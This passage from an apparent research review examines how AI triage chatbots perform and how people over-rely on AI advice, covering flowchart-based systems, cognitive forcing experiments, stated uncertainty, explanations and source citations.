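With this instruction, the models also made very different mistakes. GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the cases that needed it, but sent people to a professional in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked for more information or suggested self-care. Gemini Pro made the second mistake in 14.6% of cases, but failed to recommend professional care in 63.7% of the cases that called for it.

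CARE-Bench measures whether a model recognises that it needs more information, but it does not test whether the model's question is good, because the patient's next message is the same whatever the model asks. Still, the instruction left most of the problem unsolved, which gives developers a reason to build the questions into the software rather than rely on the model to decide when to ask.

### Following a flowchart

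*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* describes TriageMD, a chatbot that questions people by following one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. Each flowchart is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation, such as self-care or emergency evaluation. One part of the system picks the flowchart, another interprets the person's replies, and a third puts the next question into everyday words. The system moves on only when it classifies a reply as clear.

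The researchers tested the system on replies written by LLMs and found that it handled 99.10% of them acceptably. When it did not understand a reply, they counted this as acceptable if it stayed on the same question and did not guess. It stayed on the same question for about 76% of vague replies. That is safer than guessing, but a real user might tire of answering the same question again.

Picking the flowchart was the weaker step. The system chose the right one for 84.66% of opening statements, and often chose the wrong one when someone mentioned two related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The right flowchart was among the three closest matches 95.29% of the time, so the researchers suggest showing all three to the user. But the user would then have to help choose, and a layperson may not know whether the chest pain or the breathlessness matters more.

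The study involved no patients and tested the choice of flowchart separately from the handling of replies, so it doesn't show how often a whole conversation would end in the right recommendation.

### How ALLMTS takes the final decision away from the model

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, applied the same idea to guidelines that nurses use in telephone triage. Their system works from the note that a nurse writes during a call:

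1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling.
2. A search narrows 314 guidelines down to a shortlist, and the model picks one.
3. The guideline lists yes-or-no questions under each disposition, from calling an ambulance down to home care. The model answers all of them from the note and treats anything the note doesn't mention as a "no".
4. A fixed rule goes through the answers from the most urgent disposition down, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation. Some questions instead redirect the case to a more suitable guideline, where the system answers a new set of questions.

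One question, for example, is whether the patient has vomited red blood or material that looks like coffee grounds, not counting a few red streaks that appeared only once. The model judges whether the note fits this description, but it doesn't decide how urgent the finding is. A nurse who disagrees with the recommendation can see which answer led to it.

The researchers compared four methods on 566 invented notes, using GPT-5.2 for all of them.

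| Method | Right disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model with the text of the chosen guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. Making it answer every question and applying the fixed rule added another five percentage points. On a subset of 50 notes, ALLMTS was correct 98% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a panel of five triage nurses.

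These figures probably overstate how well the system performs. The company that owns the guidelines also produced the notes, and designed each one to test a particular question in a particular guideline. On its own, the model had to match the company's fine distinctions between 14 dispositions without seeing the guidelines. When it only had to choose between five broad levels of urgency, its accuracy rose to 67%.

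On two sets of cases from other researchers, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that many of these cases lacked the detail needed to reach a disposition without asking another question.

No laypeople took part in the tests, and the notes were much more complete than a typical opening message to a chatbot. If a note about a headache doesn't mention that the pain came on suddenly, ALLMTS will answer "no" to any question about sudden onset and may recommend less urgent care. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version that can mark an answer as unknown and ask the caller, but have not yet evaluated it.

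### What a set protocol costs

People are more likely to quit longer interviews. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website where visitors could choose a questionnaire or a chat with an LLM. Both used the same medical software to select questions and recommend a level of care.

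| | Questionnaire | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 73% | 54% |
| Median time to finish | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| Median number of symptoms and risk factors collected | 32 | 36 |

People chose which version to use, so those who picked the chat may have been more likely to give up anyway. Infermedica, the company behind the website, also employs the researchers. But if almost half of users leave before they get a recommendation, a system's accuracy among those who finish is a poor measure of how well it serves everyone who starts. Developers could ask about emergency signs first, as the guidelines behind ALLMTS would allow, so that someone who left after a minute would at least have learned whether to call an ambulance.

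Free text also gives the software more chances to make errors. In an internal check of 2,500 messages to the Symptomate chat, only 73% of the symptoms and other medical details that the LLM extracted were correct. A questionnaire avoids this extraction because people choose from listed answers, although they can still misunderstand the question.

A protocol also can't help when a case falls outside it. ALLMTS found no "yes" in 9 of the 566 notes, even though the company had written every note to fit a guideline. Members of the public will bring more of these cases, such as two unrelated problems at once or a sick child, whom the adult-only guidelines don't cover. ALLMTS gives no recommendation in these cases. If a nurse can take over, that is safer than defaulting to home care.

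Choosing the wrong guideline may be more dangerous, because the system can still give a definite recommendation backed by a complete record of questions and answers. The record would help a nurse find the mistake, but a layperson would have little reason to suspect one.

Even people who finish the interview may ignore the result. Symptomate users could say afterwards whether they intended to follow its recommendation. Among those advised to go to an emergency department, 23.7% of chat users and 10.5% of questionnaire users said they would. Among those advised to call an ambulance, the figures were 11.5% and 4.9%. Only 31.2% of chat users and 5.9% of questionnaire users answered this survey, so the true shares could be quite different. Some visitors may also have been trying out the website with invented symptoms. But if the figures are roughly right, most people with a dangerous headache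 would not plan to go to hospital even after answering every question and receiving the correct advice.

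## Does making people think before they accept advice reduce errors?

Making people think before they accept AI advice can help them reject it when it is wrong, but in the main experiments it has seldom made decisions more accurate overall, often because people also made more mistakes when the AI was right. The clearest improvement came from paying people for correct answers and telling them at once whether each answer was right. Someone deciding at home what to do about a headache can't get that immediate feedback. Most of the experiments also used everyday tasks, such as choosing food or comparing faces, in which people could find a mistake by looking harder, which a layperson with a medical question often can't do.

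### Why people stop checking

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each piece of advice, because doing so takes effort. People form a general view of how good the AI is, then follow or ignore its advice out of habit. An explanation may not break the habit, since people can take its presence as a sign of competence without reading it closely. The theory draws on a common distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking is good enough for most daily decisions, so people rarely switch to slow thinking unless something interrupts them.

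The way people use chatbots fits this theory. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. People who opened the chat in the first experiment followed more than 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, according to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*.

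Those figures don't prove that habit is to blame, because people who check carefully but can't tell right answers from wrong ones would also follow both at similar rates. In a thesis by Zhang, lay users were especially prone to over-rely on AI when decisions were difficult, which suggests a lack of knowledge, and after repeated use, which suggests a habit. Making people think can break a habit, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to judge the advice.

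### How the designs work

Cognitive forcing was used in medicine before researchers tried several versions of it with AI advice. Doctors may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgement did.

| Design | What the person with the sudden headache would do |
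|---|---|
| Answer first | Choose between home and hospital, then see the advice and keep or change the choice |
| Wait for the advice | Spend, say, 30 seconds thinking before the advice appears |
| Ask for the advice | Press a button to see it, or decide without it |
| Question its assumptions | Say what the advice takes for granted before moving on |
| See part of the explanation | Read some of the reasons and work out the rest |

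Requiring people to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it gives them a chance to form their own view before the advice can influence it. Having them question assumptions or fill in a partial explanation directs their attention to the advice.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs in the table on 199 adults in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

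A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and some of them also saw how confident the AI was. The rest used one of the three forcing designs. Each person could work under two of these conditions, one after the other.

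| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs prevented a little under half of the harm caused by its advice. People still did much worse than those who had never seen the advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

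Forced reflection also did not significantly improve results overall. The AI's advice was right on three quarters of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that correct choices of ingredient on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This drop was smaller than the gain on the questions where the AI was wrong, but it affected three times as many questions, so it cancelled most of that gain.

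The paper also reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the direct comparison between immediate advice and forcing is less striking. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 with immediate advice and 3.72 with forcing, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.78 and 3.62. Chance could explain both differences. People did find the forcing designs clearly more complex (2.95 against 2.64).

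The evidence that people dislike being made to think first is mainly a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. But people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, so the better performance may have caused the low ratings. Still, even mild annoyance could matter outside the laboratory. The participants were paid to finish, whereas someone at home can close the app or switch to a chatbot that answers immediately.

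### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 77 to 86 participants, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. None of the designs meant to make people think before accepting its advice significantly changed overall accuracy compared with giving the advice immediately.

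In the first experiment, people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and they did so for 26.5% of pairs. They tended to follow advice they had asked for, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, the AI's mistakes didn't mislead them, but they made more mistakes themselves.

In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's answer but had to ask for its similarity score for the faces. Those who asked were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. They had probably asked because they already doubted its answer, and the score did not reassure them.

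In the third experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

| | Advice at once | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
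| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The totals from the third experiment show the opposite. People rejected correct advice less often than when they saw the advice at once, but their final answer matched a wrong AI answer more often (2.82% of decisions, compared with 2.12%). In most of those matches, the person and the AI had made the same mistake independently, so nothing prompted the person to reconsider.

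The break-even formula fits this task well because the task had only two options. When an AI is right 92.5% of the time, an increase of one percentage point in agreement with its right answers offsets an increase of about 12 points in agreement with its wrong ones. The selective design raised agreement with wrong answers by 9.3 points, from 28.3% to 37.6% of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Agreement with right answers had to rise by about 0.8 points to offset this, and it rose by 1.7. Accuracy therefore rose from 92.3% to 93.2%, although chance could explain the difference.

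That calculation treats both errors as equally harmful. The selective design is worse if agreeing with a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The difference in harm would easily be that large for a triage chatbot that mistakes emergencies for minor complaints. If someone with a bleed around the brain thinks it is a migraine and the chatbot agrees, a system that steps in only after a disagreement will do nothing.

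### Questioning the advice itself

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that made people examine an AI's plan. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans. Before giving a final judgement, participants did one of four things:

- chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed
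- chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed
- answered both kinds of question
- clicked a button to proceed

People who questioned assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and those who answered "what if" questions over-relied most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that questioning assumptions reduces over-reliance.

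The result became even less certain when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. After that adjustment, people who questioned assumptions had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than people with no questions, which is the opposite of what the simple averages suggest.

According to the paper's abstract, users found the "what if" questions more helpful, but the ratings for the two kinds of question did not differ significantly. People rated the two kinds together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their judgements. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried both kinds, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the "what if" questions.

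The two prompts also differed in how much help they gave. For the assumption questions, GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step, and participants could choose one or enter their own. The "what if" questions followed a fixed template. Any advantage of the assumption questions may therefore have come from the suggestions rather than the extra thinking.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether leaving gaps in an explanation makes people think. In the study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and 210 others corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better, so having to fill in the gaps did not make up for the missing information.

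### Payment and immediate feedback

Another way to get people to check AI advice is to make checking more worthwhile. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people over-rely less when the effort and benefits involved in engaging with an AI's explanation change. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback.

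| | No bonuses or feedback | Bonuses and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved a puzzle without access to the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows include only puzzles for which people chose to consult the chatbot. Bonuses and feedback made people better at rejecting wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. This supports the theory that people often follow advice out of habit, because participants caught about twice as many of the chatbot's mistakes once they had more reason to check, even though nobody had taught them how to solve the puzzles.

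Even so, they followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. They also solved fewer puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong than with no chatbot.

Someone with a dangerous headache has far more at stake than 20 cents, but they won't learn immediately whether staying at home was a mistake, and by the time they do it may be too late. Shaw and Nave tested bonuses and feedback only in combination, so their experiment doesn't establish whether high stakes would be enough without feedback.

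Feedback may also help less with a more accurate model. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong on about half the puzzles, so participants soon had evidence that they needed to check its answers. With a model that is right nine times out of ten, feedback would mostly reward people for following the model's advice, and might strengthen the habit the safeguard is supposed to break, accepting advice without checking it.

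Time pressure makes checking harder. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the time limit. A frightened person who wants a quick answer may have similar trouble checking it.

In Dolan's report, Shaw advises people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking to form their own answer before consulting AI. The puzzle experiments did not test this advice, because participants with access to the chatbot could open it whenever they liked.

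### Who benefits most

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | Higher half: advice at once | Higher half: forcing | Lower half: advice at once | Lower half: forcing |
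|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the ingredient the AI suggested | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers warn that forcing people to think could widen the gap between those who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't. Over-reliance and the failure rate for the full task fell significantly only in the half who enjoyed it more. But both halves got better at choosing the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The researchers also analysed each half separately, which doesn't show that one benefited more than the other.

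With immediate advice, people in the lower half followed the wrong suggestion less often than those in the higher half, but they chose some other wrong ingredient more often (38% of the time, compared with 16%). Making them more sceptical of the AI would not have been enough, because they also needed help with the task.

Other studies found a similar pattern. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, whether the chatbot was right or wrong had less effect on people with a high need for cognition and on people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability, but more effect on people who trusted AI more.

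In an experiment closer to a high-stakes decision, 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, especially among people with a low need for cognition. Pain, fear and tiredness probably make anyone less willing to think hard, so a safeguard that depends on effort may be weakest when someone is ill.

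### Can a layperson find the mistake?

Thinking harder helps if people can already see or know what they need to spot the error. In the face-matching experiment, they could look at the photographs again. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer in 59% of cases where it was right and only 16% where it was wrong, so the second look helped them tell good advice from bad. But rereading a chatbot's reply won't teach someone with a sudden headache that the speed of onset matters if the reply doesn't mention it.

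Answering before seeing the advice can at best preserve the judgement that people would have made without AI. In the Berlin trial of Ada and ChatGPT, laypeople recognised about two thirds of emergencies before they saw any advice. If a chatbot then wrongly told all of them to wait, about a third of the emergencies would still go unrecognised even if everyone who had been right kept their answer. The share would probably be higher in practice, because the cases that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people.

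People can also stick to a wrong first answer. In the face-matching experiment, they did so 41% of the time when correct advice contradicted them. Answering first did not increase the total amount of correct advice they rejected, but they were already good at the task, with about 88% of their first answers correct. A layperson who has just ticked "stay at home" may have much less reason for confidence and still resist correct advice to call an ambulance.

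A more useful prompt for laypeople might therefore give them something specific to check. They would need medical knowledge to answer "What could be wrong with this advice?" With a note that the advice assumes the headache came on gradually, they would know which fact matters and whether it was true. Ghosh and colleagues tested assumption questions that worked somewhat like this, but only for writing tasks and with uncertain results.

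Repeated use is another problem. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions. Someone who must answer a question before every reply may learn to click anything to get past it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing people to reflect worsened their bias towards automated advice, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. Shaw told Dolan that the next step was to study medical, legal and educational settings, where people would use AI for decisions with real consequences.

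To limit the burden, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. This would fail whenever the model was confident but wrong. Requiring a check whenever a triage chatbot advises staying at home would avoid that problem, but people with minor complaints would see the check often.

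## Do stated doubts, explanations and sources help people catch wrong answers?

Unlike a general disclaimer, stated doubts, explanations and sources are specific to each answer. In one experiment, putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of medical answers helped people reject wrong ones. In another, confidence scores and highlighted words did not make people's answers more accurate. Explanations tend to make readers accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Links to sources protect only people who open them and can judge what they find, and many never open them.

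### When a confidence score is useful

A chatbot could add a statement of doubt to its advice about a sudden headache but not to its advice about a blister. This would help readers only if such statements appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain should be right. The table shows three invented chatbots that each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right.

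| | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| | 65% | 400 | 260 | 140 |
| Chatbot B | 95% | 900 | 740 | 160 |
| | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Chatbot C | 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Someone who double-checks only the less certain answers would check 400 of chatbot A's answers, including 140 of its 200 mistakes. With chatbot B, they would check 100 answers, including only 40 mistakes. Chatbot B's other 160 mistakes have a 95% label, although only 82% of the answers with that label are right. Readers may accept these mistakes more readily than they would without a label.

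Chatbot C is perfectly calibrated, but its label is the same for every answer, so it helps no more than a disclaimer. A useful signal must also discriminate, which means it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Developers can estimate a model's confidence by using the probability it gave each word, asking it for a figure, or asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), current methods often produce high confidence even for wrong answers.

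Users can repeat a question themselves, which would sometimes have exposed GPT-5's inconsistent triage advice. But matching answers can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same unsafe advice, as gpt-4o-mini did in the Japanese audit.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of doubts expressed in words. They gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers were adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone could also look things up elsewhere.

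In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another group, half began with an impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubts didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

People got 63.9% of the questions right when the AI's answers included no doubts, 72.8% when the doubts were worded in the first person, and 67.9% when they were worded impersonally. The improvement with first-person doubts was statistically significant, but chance could explain the improvement with impersonal ones. The table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

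| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never any doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

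With both kinds of doubt, people did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. This breakdown comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the overall result. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the doubts still did worse than people who had no AI.

By the break-even formula, adding first-person doubt at random would improve readers' accuracy only if the model was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 57%. Both figures assume that readers would react as they did in this experiment.

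Stated doubt can help readers more when a model adds it only to the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose chatbot A added first-person doubt only to its 400 less certain answers. Its readers would avoid about 12 mistakes and reject about 8 more right answers. If it added the doubt to all 1,000 answers, they would avoid about 17 mistakes but reject 24 more right answers. The gain from adding doubt selectively is small in this example, though readers might respond more strongly to the doubt once they learned that it marked less reliable answers.

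Stated doubt probably works partly by prompting people to search for themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the doubted answers and 23.0% of the others. Having an AI answer at all reduced searching by much more than doubt increased it, from 92.9% of people without an AI answer to 19.1% of those who saw AI answers without doubts.

Doubt expressed in the first person helped most, but it also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal doubt did not reduce willingness. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the more effective wording.

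Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I am sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. By contrast, people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that came with a stated doubt, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed the doubt and restored their confidence.

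### Scores and highlighted words

A single statement of doubt at the start of a reply doesn't show which part may be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 American graduates who didn't work in medicine eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same text, but three of the four groups also saw an estimate of the model's uncertainty, either for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word, with less certain words in darker red.

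| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. But in the law-school experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting improbable words had lowered acceptance of both right and wrong advice. Developers therefore can't assume that highlighting makes people more careful.

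One reason may be that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model can split the probability between "doctor" and "physician", a choice that makes no difference to the patient, and still give a high probability to the wrong dose.

Showing uncertainty for each step had a different drawback. People in that group searched the web less, and their odds of clicking a link were less than half those of people who saw no uncertainty. One said they had not checked because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The display was meant to help people decide what to check, but some seem to have relied on it instead of checking.

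The researchers did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, so their study tested the signals that current methods produce. Calibrated signals might work better. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with a music recommender in which accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. But people can easily recognise a bad song recommendation, unlike a bad diagnosis.

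### What readers think the model knows

Even if a model has a good internal estimate of its own accuracy, readers may never learn it. In UC Irvine (2025), the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how much a model "knows" and how much people think it knows. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well models and people can tell right answers from wrong ones. People in his team's study generally overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers, but both gaps can shrink if explanations are worded to reflect the model's confidence.

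With the headache, a model might give migraine only a slightly higher probability than a bleed, then write two confident paragraphs about migraine. The reader couldn't tell from the text how close the two probabilities were. The answer would need to state that the two conditions were hard to tell apart and that a bleed is an emergency. Even this would fail if the model were wrongly certain of migraine, because the reader would come to believe the same wrong answer.

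### How explanations make wrong answers convincing

Laypeople often lack the knowledge a specialist would use to check an explanation, so they have to judge it by qualities such as detail, clarity and correct terminology. LLMs can produce explanations with these qualities as easily for wrong answers as for right ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that users mistake fluency and length for accuracy. Longer answers also take more work to check.

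Tone can have a similar effect. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that used emojis and offered further help. People were significantly more likely to agree with wrong answers from the warm chatbot. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was about as large, but could be due to chance.

If explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, their effect on the accuracy of people's decisions depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that, on a task with two options, an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 60% to 70%. People's accuracy then rises from 76% to 84% if the model is right 90% of the time, but stays at 60% if the model is right half the time. A developer with an accurate model could therefore report that explanations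 improve decisions, even though users catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

Some explanations reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting it. For example, a reply might call a sudden headache harmless and then list sudden onset as a sign of an emergency. Readers can spot the conflict without medical training, and people follow wrong answers less often when the explanation is inconsistent. But they get no such warning when the explanation consistently supports the wrong answer.

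### When a source helps

A source can give a layperson evidence that didn't come from the model, which an explanation can't. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations raised trust even though they supported the claims poorly.

Both can happen because a link affects readers before they open it. It suggests that somebody has documented the claim, and a familiar name such as the NHS makes the claim more believable. Readers have to open the page and read it to find out that it is about something else or supports only half of the sentence. One participant in the experiment by Kim and colleagues assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Across the groups that saw AI answers, people clicked a link in about a third of cases but said they had relied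 on their own reading of the linked sources in about two thirds.

Many chatbot replies refer to authority without offering a link. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable statement or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbots invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of their messages but included a web address in only 1.33%. The true difference is probably smaller, because about a third of the phrases that the software flagged in a small check were false alarms, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw at the time. Still, readers cannot check a claim made "according to medical guidelines" unless the reply identifies the guideline.

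### How often do people check?

In the same conversations, users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable messages. When they didn't object, some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, but the records don't include link clicks or searches outside the chat. An AI model sorted the users' replies, and nobody measured how many objections it missed.

When the chatbot's message expressed uncertainty, the chance that a user would ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to simply carrying on, was only about 10% higher. This is a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary hedging to prompt much checking.

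People often check an answer inside a chat by asking "Are you sure?" The reply can reveal inconsistency, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same model that gave the original answer.

Yazan and colleagues had people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and used a browser extension to log the pages they visited. Among the participants, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. That depended far more on the person, and the people who trusted chatbots most did the least checking.

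People also rarely used the chatbot's links, which made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. They probably checked more than they would have at home, because each question came with a search button and they knew the extension was recording them.

Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up support for them. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy overall, but when cases where the first chatbot was right and wrong were analysed separately, the benefit was clear only when it was right. A second chatbot may therefore have done more to reassure people about right answers than to help them spot wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online even made people 18–22% more likely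 to rate false or misleading articles as true.

### What careful checking looks like

Liu and colleagues planted plausible mistakes in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people recruited from two universities as they used it. The tasks were to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The mistakes included altered details from the article, wrong admission prices and attractions that weren't in the city.

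People who let fewer mistakes through tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. When planning the trip, they copied less of its text and often edited what they had pasted. Those who let more mistakes through pasted whole paragraphs, up to five or six times a minute, and edited little. In the ranking task, they went back to the chatbot for each decision.

Nine people hesitated for a long time, asked the chatbot about its answer and then accepted it anyway. They noticed that they were unsure, but questioning the chatbot could not have helped because the researchers had told it to defend its mistakes.

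These patterns show that the number of questions people ask the chatbot is a poor measure of how much they check its answers. Editing text or reading first may not itself prevent over-reliance, because careful people may be more likely to do both and may also know more.

### What can a layperson verify?

People can check a statement if they can easily find reliable evidence and tell whether it agrees with the statement. Phone numbers can be checked this way. In the Oxford trial, a chatbot gave foreign numbers, and a quick look at an official British page would have revealed the mistake.

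| What the chatbot provides | What a layperson can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number or address | Whether it matches the organisation's own website | Very little |
| A quoted rule or deadline | Whether the official text contains it and is still in force | Whether an exception applies to them |
| A cited medical page | Whether the page exists and supports the sentence | Whether it fits their case |
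| An assumption about them, such as a gradual headache | Whether it is true | Whether the chatbot has missed something else |
| A diagnosis | Whether the listed symptoms match theirs | Whether they have the condition |

A diagnosis is hard to verify because the decisive evidence may not be on any web page. Telling a migraine from a bleed around the brain can take an examination and a scan. Someone who looks up migraine will find their symptoms listed and may feel reassured, although the same symptoms could fit a bleed.

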